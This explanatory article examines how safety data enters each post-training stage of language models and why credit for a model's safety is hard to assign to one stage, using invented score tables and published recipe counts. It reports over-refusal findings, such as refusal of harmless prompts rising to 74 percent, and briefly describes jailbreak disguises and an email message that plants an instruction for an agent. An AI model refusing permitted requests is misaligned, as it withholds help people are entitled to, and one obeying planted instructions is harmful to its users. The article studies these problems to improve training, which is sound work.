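# Safety data in every post-training stage, and why it is hard to credit one stage with a model's safety

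## Training stages, safety data and three ways to credit a stage

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large collection of documents. It absorbs a great deal of knowledge this way, but it doesn't learn to consistently answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is all the later training that turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that can use tools such as a browser or a file system.

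Developers usually divide post-training into stages, typically supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning (RL). The stages are named after training methods, so their names don't show what the data teach. Developers can put examples about harmful requests into any stage and often put them into more than one, as the data table for the open model family Olmo 3 in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows. This makes it hard to know which stage deserves credit when a finished model declines a dangerous request. Part of the difficulty is that a stage's contribution can be measured in at least three reasonable ways, which can give very different answers for the same model.

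### What each stage trains on

SFT trains a model to imitate example responses. Each training item pairs a prompt with a finished response, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of that response. For example, a prompt that asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages might be paired with a response that declines, gives a reason and offers to help with a conversation about trust. The item includes no example of a bad response.

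A preference-tuning item contains one prompt and two responses, with the better one marked. For the request about private messages, the better response declines and the worse one recommends spyware. In the older form of preference tuning, developers train a separate reward model to predict which response a judge would prefer, then use RL to push the language model towards higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), now the common method, needs no reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and trains the language model so that, relative to the copy, the preferred response gains more probability than the rejected one. Because only this difference matters, the preferred response can become less likely during training, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further.

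Most preference pairs have nothing to do with safety. For example, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open post-training recipe, includes a set of pairs built from prompts with checkable constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. A model loosened one constraint in each prompt, and the answer to the loosened prompt became the rejected response to the original.

An RL item consists of a prompt and a way to score whatever the model writes, with no response supplied. The model produces several attempts, the scorer grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, the scorer can be a few lines of code. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of 10 when the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No such check exists for the request about private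 messages, so the score has to come from a reward model or from a judge model that reads the response.

*SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) describes a safety pipeline for models that read images, with a different data format for each of its three training stages. Its SFT items contain an input, a reasoning trace and a response. Its DPO items contain a good and a poor version of the trace and response. Its RL items contain only inputs, none of which appear in the SFT or DPO data.

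The stages also depend on one another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarises them by saying that SFT gives a model form, preference tuning gives it taste and RL gives it judgment. RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. If every attempt at a task fails, every attempt gets the same score and RL has nothing to learn from. In one case it describes, a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples made some attempts succeed, and RL could then start working. The same logic should apply to refusals, since a model that never refuses gives RL no refusals to reward. However, *What Broke & Why* notes that developers often skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning or agent work.

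### Kinds of safety data

Safety data are examples that developers choose in order to teach a model how to handle harmful, borderline or adversarial requests. The simplest kind pairs a plainly harmful request with a refusal. A small number of these pairs can have a large effect. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed 1,000 of them into 20,000 ordinary instruction examples, so that safety data made up just under 5 percent of the mix, and used SFT to train three models on it. Two of the three then resisted more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but all three also began to refuse more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

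That side effect is why safety data also includes borderline requests with helpful answers. Lu and colleagues give the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. They attribute the side effect to similarity between prompts, because training on one prompt also changes the model's responses to similar ones. They measured this similarity through the model's gradients, the quantities that determine how each example changes the weights. Harmful prompts and harmless but alarming ones were similar on this measure, and SFT did not separate them, so refusals spread from one group to the other. The borderline data in *WildGuard* (2024) includes both harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones on the surface and harmless prompts about topics that really are sensitive.

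Adversarial requests, or jailbreaks, disguise a harmful request so that the model fails to treat it as harmful. Training data for these requests also need harmless counterparts. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) sorts its training set into four types: direct harmful, direct benign, adversarial harmful and adversarial benign. Adversarial benign prompts are written like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous. The set contains 82,728 adversarial harmful items and 78,706 adversarial benign ones, so the disguise is a poor clue to whether the model should refuse.

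Safety data is not a clearly defined category. The safety portion of Tülu 3 also covers requests that a model should not simply go along with for reasons other than harm, such as questions that lack information or treat the model as a person. A developer who removes the safety data from a stage may therefore also remove training on how to handle these requests.

An agent can do harm mostly through its actions. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to an email account to summarise the day's messages, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole address book to a stranger. The agent should finish the summary and ignore the instruction. If a user asks it to clear out old files, it should check with the user before deleting anything it cannot restore. Neither request is harmful, so training the agent to give a stock refusal would be a mistake. *Learning When to Act or Refuse*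 (2026) uses about 2,000 agent tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be completed in either a safe or an unsafe way. *AgentBoundary* (2026) labels each reasoning step as safe and useful, unsafe, or safe but needlessly cautious, and supplies a minimally edited replacement for any step that is unsafe or too cautious.

Refusals learned in conversation may not carry over unchanged to tasks that involve tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with tools still held substantial information about whether a request was harmful, but the threshold at which this information led to a refusal was different, and small disturbances changed the result more easily. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it.

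### Unsafe rate and over-refusal

Papers on this subject often report two measures. The unsafe rate is the fraction of harmful requests to which a model gives harmful help. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and researchers usually report it as the fraction of harmless but risky-looking prompts that a model refuses. A low unsafe rate means little on its own, because a model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero.

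In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulative political persuasion. Its average unsafe rate on three much broader benchmarks fell from 26.26 percent to 0.14 percent, but over-refusal rose from 2 percent to 74 percent on XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming wording. Anyone who looked only at the unsafe rate would have concluded that the training had almost solved the problem.

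The same experiments show that the trade-off depends on the data. When López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless prompts written to closely resemble the harmful ones, over-refusal on new harmless prompts of this kind fell from 32.94 percent to 4.16 percent. Refusal of similar harmful prompts fell less, from 91.88 percent to 87.72 percent.

If SFT teaches a model to refuse too broadly, a later stage that corrects this may raise the unsafe rate slightly while making the model better overall. A single safety average can hide this tradeoff. The safety score in Tülu 3, for instance, combines tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of answering harmless ones. A model can also answer a harmful request with something vague or useless that is neither a refusal nor harmful help, so the unsafe rate and the refusal rate don't necessarily add up to 100%.

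### Three answers to one question

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer has a pipeline with two stages, SFT and then RL. The developer trains the whole pipeline four times, always with the ordinary data in both stages, and changes only which stages contain safety data. The safety score is 100 minus the unsafe rate in percent, so higher is better.

| Stages with safety data | Final safety score (invented) |
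|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| SFT only | 80 |
| RL only | 85 |
| Both | 93 |

In the run with safety data in both stages, the developer also tests the model after SFT, and it scores 90. How much did RL contribute to the final score of 93?

The checkpoint difference is the score after a stage minus the score before it. For RL this is 93 − 90, or +3.

A stage's leave-out effect is the full pipeline's final score minus the final score without that stage's safety data. The full pipeline ends at 93, and without safety data in RL it ends at 80, so RL's leave-out effect is +13.

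A stage's add-in effect is the final score when only that stage has safety data minus the final score when no stage has it. For RL, this is 85 − 40, or +45.

All three calculations are correct. The +3 and +13 differ because RL also trains on ordinary data. The SFT-only run went through the same SFT stage, so it should also have scored about 90 before RL. It finished at 80, so RL on ordinary data alone lowered its score by about ten points. In the full pipeline, the safety data in RL made up for that loss and added three points. The checkpoint difference is only the net change, so it can be zero or negative for a stage even when that stage's safety data make the final model safer than it would otherwise be.

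The gap between RL's leave-out effect of +13 and its add-in effect of +45 has another cause. In this example the model learns much the same thing in both stages, so RL adds little after SFT. SFT likewise adds little when RL is already there, with an add-in effect of 40 but a leave-out effect of only 8. The total gain from all the safety data is 53 points (93 − 40), but the two add-in effects sum to 85 and the two leave-out effects to only 21.

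Stages can overlap, but one stage can also depend on another. If a model produced no refusals without SFT, RL alone would have none to reward. RL's add-in effect would then be close to zero, but its leave-out effect could be large.

Which number to use depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to drop safety data from RL needs the leave-out effect, while one deciding whether safety data in a single stage is enough needs the add-in effect. The checkpoint difference is by far the easiest to get, since anyone can compute it from released checkpoints, but it includes the effect of everything else that changed in the stage. For this reason, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which compares twelve released Olmo 3 checkpoints, notes that its comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

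Another version of the leave-out effect skips a stage altogether. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the final model's result minus the result it would have had without that stage's updates. In the invented example, skipping RL leaves the SFT checkpoint with its score of 90, so the effect is again +3. This definition always agrees with the checkpoint difference for the last stage of a pipeline, but it can differ for earlier stages because the later stages would have started from a different model.

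Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to estimate such effects without retraining, and compared the estimates with retraining runs that skipped a stage. On a task of detecting toxic comments, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 for the three stages they tested. The method had more trouble in an image-classification test with deliberately corrupted examples. It could pick out the corrupted batches when there were only a few, but did less well when the corrupted examples were spread evenly over training, because the batches were then much alike. Safety data scattered across several stages may well pose a similar problem.

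*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the clearest evidence of how much the stages of real pipelines interact, although it covers political and social opinions and not safety. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so a single sequence of stages cannot separate a stage's effects from those of earlier training. They therefore compared five training paths. In models that leaned towards one political party, a second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed the lean, while DPO on balanced data left it largely in place.

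The order of the stages also mattered. The paths used GRPO, a form of RL that scores several of the model's own answers to a prompt against one another. Models that went through DPO and then GRPO exaggerated the imbalance in their training data least, and models that went through GRPO and then DPO exaggerated it much more. Liu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: DPO makes a model so confident that its answers to a prompt look alike, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. If safety training behaves similarly, a stage's contribution to safety depends on the pipeline it is part of.

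### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

Some purposes still require a single number for each stage, with the numbers adding up to the total rise in the score. The standard way to get them is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A stage's Shapley value is how much the score rises when that stage is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the stages one at a time.

Safety data can be added to the two stages in two orders. Adding them to RL raises the score from 40 to 85 if RL comes first and from 80 to 93 if it comes second, so the gains are 45 and 13, with an average of 29. For SFT the gains are 40 and 8, with an average of 24. The two averages sum to 53, the total gain. These orders are used only in the calculation, and SFT still comes before RL in every training run.

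*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to sources of preference data. Among the properties that make the Shapley value popular, it lists the fact that the shares add up exactly to the total. It also stresses that the result depends on the chosen measure and is not a property of the data. A calculation based on over-refusal could rank SFT and RL differently from one based on the unsafe rate.

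Shapley values add up to the total gain, but they don't show how much the stages' effects overlap. In the example, the add-in effects exceed the total gain by 32 points, which either stage could have supplied alone. The Shapley method subtracts half of that overlap from each stage's add-in effect, leaving 29 points for RL (45 − 16) and 24 for the other stage (40 − 16). An equal split is a sensible convention, but nothing in the four scores shows that half of the overlap belongs to RL. Someone who knew only the figures 29 and 24 might expect the score to fall by 29 points if the developer took the safety data out of RL, when it would fall by 13.

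### Why three stages need eight runs

With preference tuning added, the pipeline has three stages, each with or without safety data. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the pipeline: one with no safety data, three with safety data in one stage, three with it in two stages, and one with it in all three. Measuring the leave-out effects requires the version with safety data in every stage and the three versions that leave it out of one stage. Measuring the add-in effects requires the version with no safety data and the three versions with it in only one stage, so measuring both sets of effects requires all eight versions.

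The Shapley value also uses all of them. It now averages RL's contribution over four backgrounds: no other safety data, safety data in SFT only, safety data in preference tuning only, and safety data in both. The first and last each get a weight of one third, and the other two each get one sixth.

Tamine and colleagues need only seven training runs for three sources of preference data, because their version with no data is just the starting model. Here, the version with no safety data needs an eighth run, because all three stages still train on their ordinary data. Their paper also offers a shortcut that requires only one run per source. It relies on a proof that, under perfect optimization, the changes made by DPO and related methods add up regardless of order. That proof does not cover a pipeline that moves from SFT through DPO to RL.

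A developer can reuse checkpoints so that two SFT runs feed four preference-tuning runs, which feed eight RL runs, for a total of 14 stage runs instead of 24. But one unusually good or bad SFT run would then affect four of the eight final scores.

Such luck is a concern because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are controlled by a number called the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that comparing two recipes after training each once assumes that the same recipe would give the same score twice. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote. The most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) is a small Llama model whose harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 after training that differed only in the seed, although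 randomness in generating the answers added to the spread.

Scores also vary between seeds in larger models. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with different seeds and found that the average score across all skills ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for their 8-billion-parameter model, but from 70.0 to 72.6 for their 70-billion-parameter model. A checkpoint difference of +3, like the one in the invented example, would be hard to distinguish from noise of that size. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), an account of building a very small Turkish model, reports that scores varied as much between seeds as between recipes, and that the project then adopted three seeds per round. Applying the same rule to a three-stage pipeline would increase the number of runs from eight to 24.

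## What published recipes put into each stage

Reading a recipe, a developer's own account of how it trained a model, is much easier than running a large pipeline 24 times. The most detailed recipes list every dataset in every stage with its size, so anyone can work out a stage's safety share, which is the number of safety examples divided by the number of all examples in that stage. The share shows whether a stage contains safety data and roughly how much. There are several reasons not to treat it as a measure of how much the stage contributes to the model's safety.

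### Two recipes with full counts

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, has published detailed training-data counts for two generations of models. The older generation, Tülu 3 (2024), is now mainly of historical interest, though the institute still uses its safety prompts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer family, whose two main versions are Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. The totals below cover the datasets that each recipe lists under safety. 7B and 32B refer to a model's size in billions of parameters.

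| Model and stage | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, SFT | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3, preference pool | 63,695 | 425,145 | 15.0% |
| Tülu 3, RL | No safety category | 29,946 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, SFT | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, SFT | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Think, RL | No safety category | 104,869 | – |
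| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, RL | No safety category | 171,950 | – |

The share of safety examples in the SFT mix fell by more than half between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct, but their number hardly changed. Both recipes draw on the same three safety datasets, while the rest of the mix grew from about 830,000 examples to about 2 million. The counts alone can't show whether a model learns less about safety from the same prompts when they are mixed with more mathematics and code.

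The safety share is also different from the share of refusals, because WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and CoCoNot supplies incomplete or unanswerable questions. Recipes can also reuse prompts with new responses. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues took the safety prompts from Tülu 3 and had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and answers.

The 15.0 percent for Tülu 3 is a share of a pool of prompts, and neither of the final DPO mixes used the whole pool. Lambert and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 preference pairs and their 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302. They list these pairs by origin, with no entry for safety. The safety prompts were probably among the 116,355 prompts reused from SFT. If those were a random sample of the SFT prompts, which the recipe doesn't establish, they would include about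 13,700 safety prompts, or 5 percent of the smaller model's mix.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data, had a similar problem with OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo 2's preference data include 117,025 prompts labelled only as reused from SFT. Without a record of which dataset each prompt came from, *OLMo-Detect* could not determine how many prompts in the original datasets were unused.

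The effect of safety prompts in preference data depends on how the preferred and rejected responses are chosen, not just on the number of prompts. For Tülu 3, a judge model rated responses on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. The preferred response to a dangerous request therefore depended partly on whether the judge considered a refusal helpful. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used no judge and took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Such a pair may teach little about whether to refuse a harmful request if both models refuse, and it trains the model to comply if only the smaller one refuses.

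Neither Tülu 3 nor Olmo 3 has a safety category in its RL stage. Tülu 3 used mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, and Olmo 3 added coding and general chat. Some of Olmo 3's chat prompts come from the Tülu 3 SFT mix, however, and could include safety prompts that aren't labeled as such.

### What newer reports disclose

Several SFT mixes from 2026 have much smaller safety shares than Tülu 3. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, lists 79,247 safety examples in the main SFT phase, or 0.88 percent of all the SFT data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, lists about 4,000 safety examples and 822,000 conversations about using tools. Both sets came from an earlier NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Nano.

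Safety data can take a lot of work to produce even when it is a small share of the training mix. For A.X K2, the developers assigned every safety prompt to one of 50 combinations of application area and task type, aiming to reduce both harmful help and over-refusal. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a policy that specifies what kind of response a request should get. The model may offer a helpline or other support, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part of a request and ignore the rest. A moderation model then filters out responses it classifies as unsafe.

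The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, gives an unusually clear account of how a developer builds safety data. In each round, the team trained a model, searched for prompts that made it give harmful help or refuse harmless requests, and added them to the data for the next round. To produce the responses, a model with the company's safety policy in its instructions wrote several reasoning traces and answers for each request. A judge model discarded any that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model rewrote the rest so that the reasoning no longer sounded like it was reciting the policy. The team left the policy out of the instructions during training, so the model had to learn to reason about safety without it.

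These examples make up 1.6 percent of an SFT mix that Reflection AI used to train an intermediate version of Beam. The company trained one version for safety and alignment and another for capabilities, then used both as teachers for the final model. The safety teacher also went through RL, in which safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5 percent and harmful requests outnumbered harmless ones by five to one. Neither percentage is a share of the data that trained the final model directly.

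Safety data can also enter RL through the reward model. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on preference pairs built from the same datasets as its SFT safety examples. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is harmful. NVIDIA obtained the harmful responses with jailbreaks, or by prompting a model directly and using a moderation model to find the harmful answers. For a safe prompt, the preferred response is an ordinary answer and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal. These pairs are much more clearly about safety than pairs that contrast a large model with a small one, though a recipe might label both as safety preference data.

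In some RL setups, there may be no separate safety examples to count. *JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a China Mobile model whose RL rewards cover factual accuracy, safety compliance, consistent format and helpfulness. A stronger model judges responses against a set of safety rules, and violations bring a penalty. If the judge checks every response, an ordinary chat prompt can also provide safety training. The quantity that matters is then the size of the penalty relative to the other rewards, which Feng and colleagues don't report. They also used SFT to teach the model to respond to short prefixes in its instructions, such as one that asks it to deliberate and put safety first, but they don't give the number of SFT examples.

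OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two approaches to safety training. Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether to comply with a request or decline it. Safe-completion training teaches it to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. OpenAI used the first approach for its reasoning model o3 and the second for GPT-5 Thinking. Because those models differ in many other ways, OpenAI also trained a matched pair, one with each approach, on the same other data. Both received the same amount of safety training, so counting safety examples would not distinguish them.

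The table below summarises these disclosures.

| Developer | Report | Stage | Safety content | Amount disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI | Lambert and colleagues | SFT | Harmful, adversarial and harmless prompts, and other non-compliance | Yes |
| Allen Institute for AI | Lambert and colleagues | DPO | Prompts from the same datasets | Only for the pool |
| Allen Institute for AI | Ettinger and colleagues | SFT and DPO | Prompts from the same datasets, many with new responses | Yes |
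| Reflection AI | *Beam Model Technical Report* | SFT of the safety teacher | Harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | Yes, 1.6% |
| Reflection AI | *Beam Model Technical Report* | RL of the safety teacher | Harmful and harmless requests | Yes, 5% weight |
| SK Telecom | *A.X K2 Technical Report* | SFT | Responses guided by safety requirements | Yes, 0.88% in the main phase |
| NVIDIA | *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | SFT | Refusals of unsafe requests | Yes, about 4,000 |
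| NVIDIA | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Reward model for RL | Pairs that penalise harmful help and over-refusal | No |
| China Mobile | Feng and colleagues | SFT | Safety prefixes with filtered responses | No |
| China Mobile | Feng and colleagues | RL | Penalties from a judge model | No |
| OpenAI | *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* | Post-training | Refusals for o3, safe completions for GPT-5 Thinking | No |

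### Why counts are a poor measure of dose

Even exact counts are a poor measure of dose, meaning how strongly the safety data in a stage affect the model. One reason is that examples differ in length, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose that 5 of every 100 examples are refusals of 300 tokens each, and the other 95 are mathematical solutions of 6,000 tokens each. The safety data would then make up 5 percent of the examples but only about 0.3 percent of the tokens. The gap is probably smaller for Olmo 3 Think, because its safety responses also include reasoning.

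How much length matters depends on how the training software calculates the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Take two responses with n₁ and n₂ tokens, whose losses summed over all their tokens are l₁ and l₂. The software can combine them in two ways:

- (l₁ + l₂) / (n₁ + n₂), which gives every token equal weight
- (l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂) / 2, which gives every example equal weight

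If one response is a refusal of 100 tokens and the other is a solution of 9,900 tokens, the refusal has 1 percent of the weight under the first formula and 50 percent under the second. Lambert and colleagues found that some of their models scored worse than expected, largely because the software weighted examples differently depending on how it divided up a batch. They switched to summing the losses of all tokens, which gives every token equal weight.

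Repetition also distorts the counts. The SFT mix for Olmo 3 Think 7B includes 752,997 mathematics examples from one source, which repeats its prompts 16 times with different solutions. If each prompt counted only once, the safety share of the mix would rise from 4.0 percent to about 5.7 percent. Ettinger and colleagues trained on the whole SFT mix twice but on the preference data only once.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, also differs between stages. For the smaller Tülu 3 model, Lambert and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.000005 in SFT and a tenth of that, 0.0000005, in DPO. The two methods also calculate their losses differently, so an SFT example doesn't necessarily have ten times the effect of a DPO pair. Because of these differences, a share of 11.8 percent in one stage and 15.0 percent in another can't be compared directly as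 measures of how much the data affects the model.

In RL, some prompts may have no effect on the model. Ettinger and colleagues discarded any group of attempts that all received the same reward. If the reward depended only on whether the model refused, a harmful request that it refused every time would add to the count of safety prompts without changing the model.

A stage's count also leaves out earlier safety training. Ettinger and colleagues began the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so the Instruct model had already trained on tens of thousands of safety examples before it trained on the 110,295 in its own mix. Many of the prompts were probably in both mixes. The number in the table is correct for that stage, but it understates the finished model's total supervised safety training.

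### From presence to effect

Recipes are good evidence that a stage included safety data, which is enough to rule out some simple explanations. Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages both used safety prompts, so nobody can assume that only one of them taught the model about safety. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used the same underlying datasets for SFT and for the reward model, so leaving the safety data out of either stage alone could have little effect.

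The amount of training data for a skill does not show how much the data improved that skill. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments on skills other than safety. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the proportion of coding prompts in their preference data, scores on coding tests went down. Lambert and colleagues tried preference pairs meant to improve mathematics and coding, but the pairs did not raise the scores they targeted, and the team left them out of the final mix.

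The same responses can have opposite effects in different stages. Ettinger and colleagues started with a partly trained Think model that averaged 70.3 on ten tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following. Further SFT on a set of responses from a larger model reduced the average to 64.5. When they instead used those responses as the preferred ones in DPO, and poor responses from a much smaller model as the rejected ones, the average rose to 72.9. They suggest that the model had already trained on better examples, so imitating these made it worse, but it could still learn from the contrast with poor responses. If safety data behave the same way, a set of good refusals could help in one stage and have little effect or do some harm in another.

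The amount of safety data in a recipe also isn't necessarily the amount that worked best for safety. For the Olmo 3 preference data, Ettinger and colleagues chose the mix of prompts by experiment and tuned the total number of pairs. Scores on a chat test and a logic test stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The team chose a size that balanced such results across its tests. If the proportions are fixed, changing the total also changes the number of safety pairs, regardless of how many the model needs.

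## How safety content reaches data that is not labelled safety

A recipe's safety count covers only the examples that the developer labelled as safety. A stage with no safety category can still change how often a model refuses. The model brings habits from earlier training, and other safety-trained models may write or score much of the stage's data. Olmo 3 is a good case for tracing these routes because Ettinger and colleagues describe where most of its prompts, responses and scores came from.

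### Starting weights

Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so a model that refuses dangerous requests after SFT will refuse them just as often at the first step of RL, whatever the RL data contain. Models' safety at the start of a stage can differ greatly, even between models of similar size. Before adding any safety data of their own, López-Ávila and colleagues measured an average unsafe rate of 58 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than twice the rate for Qwen3-8B.

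Ettinger and colleagues tested how long inherited differences in capability last, but did not test safety. They ran 1,000 steps of RL on two 7B checkpoints, one trained with SFT only and one with SFT and then DPO. Across ten tests, the DPO checkpoint led by 2.6 points before RL (72.7 against 70.1) and by 2.2 points afterwards (74.1 against 71.9). The two models ended up about equal on a mathematics test that RL targeted directly, but the DPO model kept its lead on a chat test that RL did not improve. These were single runs, but they suggest that inherited behaviour lasts longest where the new stage trains it least. Since Olmo 3's RL stage has no safety category, the final model's refusals may depend heavily on SFT and DPO.

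Inherited training can also be hard to see in a model's responses. An intermediate Instruct model that started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint scored 3.3 points higher on average than one that did not. Models trained this way still gave short answers, with no trace of the long reasoning taught in the earlier stage.

Researchers can avoid most of this inheritance by starting from a base model, which has only been pretrained. But even a base model may have seen some assistant-style data. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected documents, to prepare the model for post-training. If those data included refusals, safety training began before the first post-training stage.

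### The reference model

The frozen copy that DPO keeps of its starting model is called the reference model, and many forms of RL use one too. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to a response y, and let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to it. The DPO loss for one pair of responses is:

−log σ( β × ( log( p(good) / p₀(good) ) − log( p(bad) / p₀(bad) ) ) )

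Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how close the model should stay to the reference. The earlier stage affects the loss through p₀. At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair, whether the earlier stage taught the model to refuse a harmful request almost always or almost never. In both cases DPO raises the refusal's probability relative to its starting value, and the loss falls. A falling loss on safety pairs is therefore not evidence that DPO taught the model to refuse.

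In RL with a KL penalty, the model generates responses and training tries to maximise the average of:

reward(y) − β × log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. For any one prompt, the distribution that maximises this objective is:

p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(reward(y) / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO comes from rearranging this formula, so the reference model plays the same role in both methods.

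An invented example shows how much the reference model can matter. Suppose it refuses a harmful request 90 percent of the time and otherwise helps, and the reward is one point higher for helping. With β = 1, the odds of a refusal fall from 9:1 to about 3.3:1, so the best model under this objective refuses 77 percent of the time. If the earlier stage had left the refusal rate at 50 percent, the same RL data and reward would lead to a refusal rate of 27 percent. With a much weaker penalty, such as β = 0.1, both models would almost never refuse. Real training stops well short of this ideal solution, but the direction of the effect is the same.

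The penalty applies directly only to prompts in the RL data. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, the penalty keeps the model's mathematical answers close to the reference model's. It protects the model's refusals only indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL term from Olmo 3's RL stage to allow larger changes to the model, and found that training remained stable. They kept a limit on each update, which compares the new model with the version that generated the current batch of responses. That version changes during training, so the limit slows the model's changes but doesn't keep it close to the DPO checkpoint. Dropping the KL term removes the reference model's influence from RL, but the DPO stage still needs a reference, and RL still starts from the DPO checkpoint's weights.

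### The model's own responses

Earlier safety training also determines how many refusals RL can reward. Olmo 3's method compares each response's score with the average for its group. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a harmful request, seven of them refusals, and the scorer gives each refusal 0.8 and the harmful answer 0.4. The average is 0.75, so each refusal is 0.05 above it and the harmful answer is 0.35 below it. Training then makes refusals more likely. If all eight responses are refusals but the scorer rates some higher than others, training changes how the model refuses and may not change how often it refuses.

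The previous stage can determine which prompts RL uses. For the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues used the starting checkpoint, the 7B DPO model, to generate eight responses to each prompt. They removed prompts with a pass rate above 62.5 percent, or more than five of the eight, and reused the filtered data for the 32B model to save computing power. Any safety prompts that went through this filter would have been more likely to stay if the 7B DPO model did badly on them. The researchers did not use the filter for the Instruct models.

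### Responses written by other models

Developers now generate most post-training responses with other models, which bring their own habits about what to refuse. Several different models wrote or scored the data for Olmo 3:

| Olmo 3 data | Source of the responses | How responses were chosen or scored |
|---|---|---|
| Think SFT: chat and safety | DeepSeek R1 | General filters |
| Think SFT: mathematics, code and precise instructions | Mostly QwQ-32B | General filters, plus automatic checks for much of the code and for instructions |
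| Think DPO | Qwen 3 32B (preferred) and Qwen 3 0.6B (rejected) | By model, with no judge |
| Instruct SFT: older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses | GPT-4.1 replacements | General filters |
| Instruct SFT: simulated tool use | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | Instructions to produce varied interactions |
| Instruct DPO | Qwen pairs, a pool of other models, and some GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 pairs | By model, or by a GPT judge |
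| RL: general chat | The Olmo model in training | Qwen 3 32B as judge |

DeepSeek R1 influenced the Think models well beyond the safety category. For the 7B model, it also wrote the responses to about 193,000 prompts from a multilingual dataset, a dataset about tables and two chat datasets. One of the chat datasets is WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. If a WildChat user asked for something dangerous, R1's answer entered the mix as chat, whether or not it was a refusal. Ettinger and colleagues clearly expected the data to pick up some of their teacher models' views, since they filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

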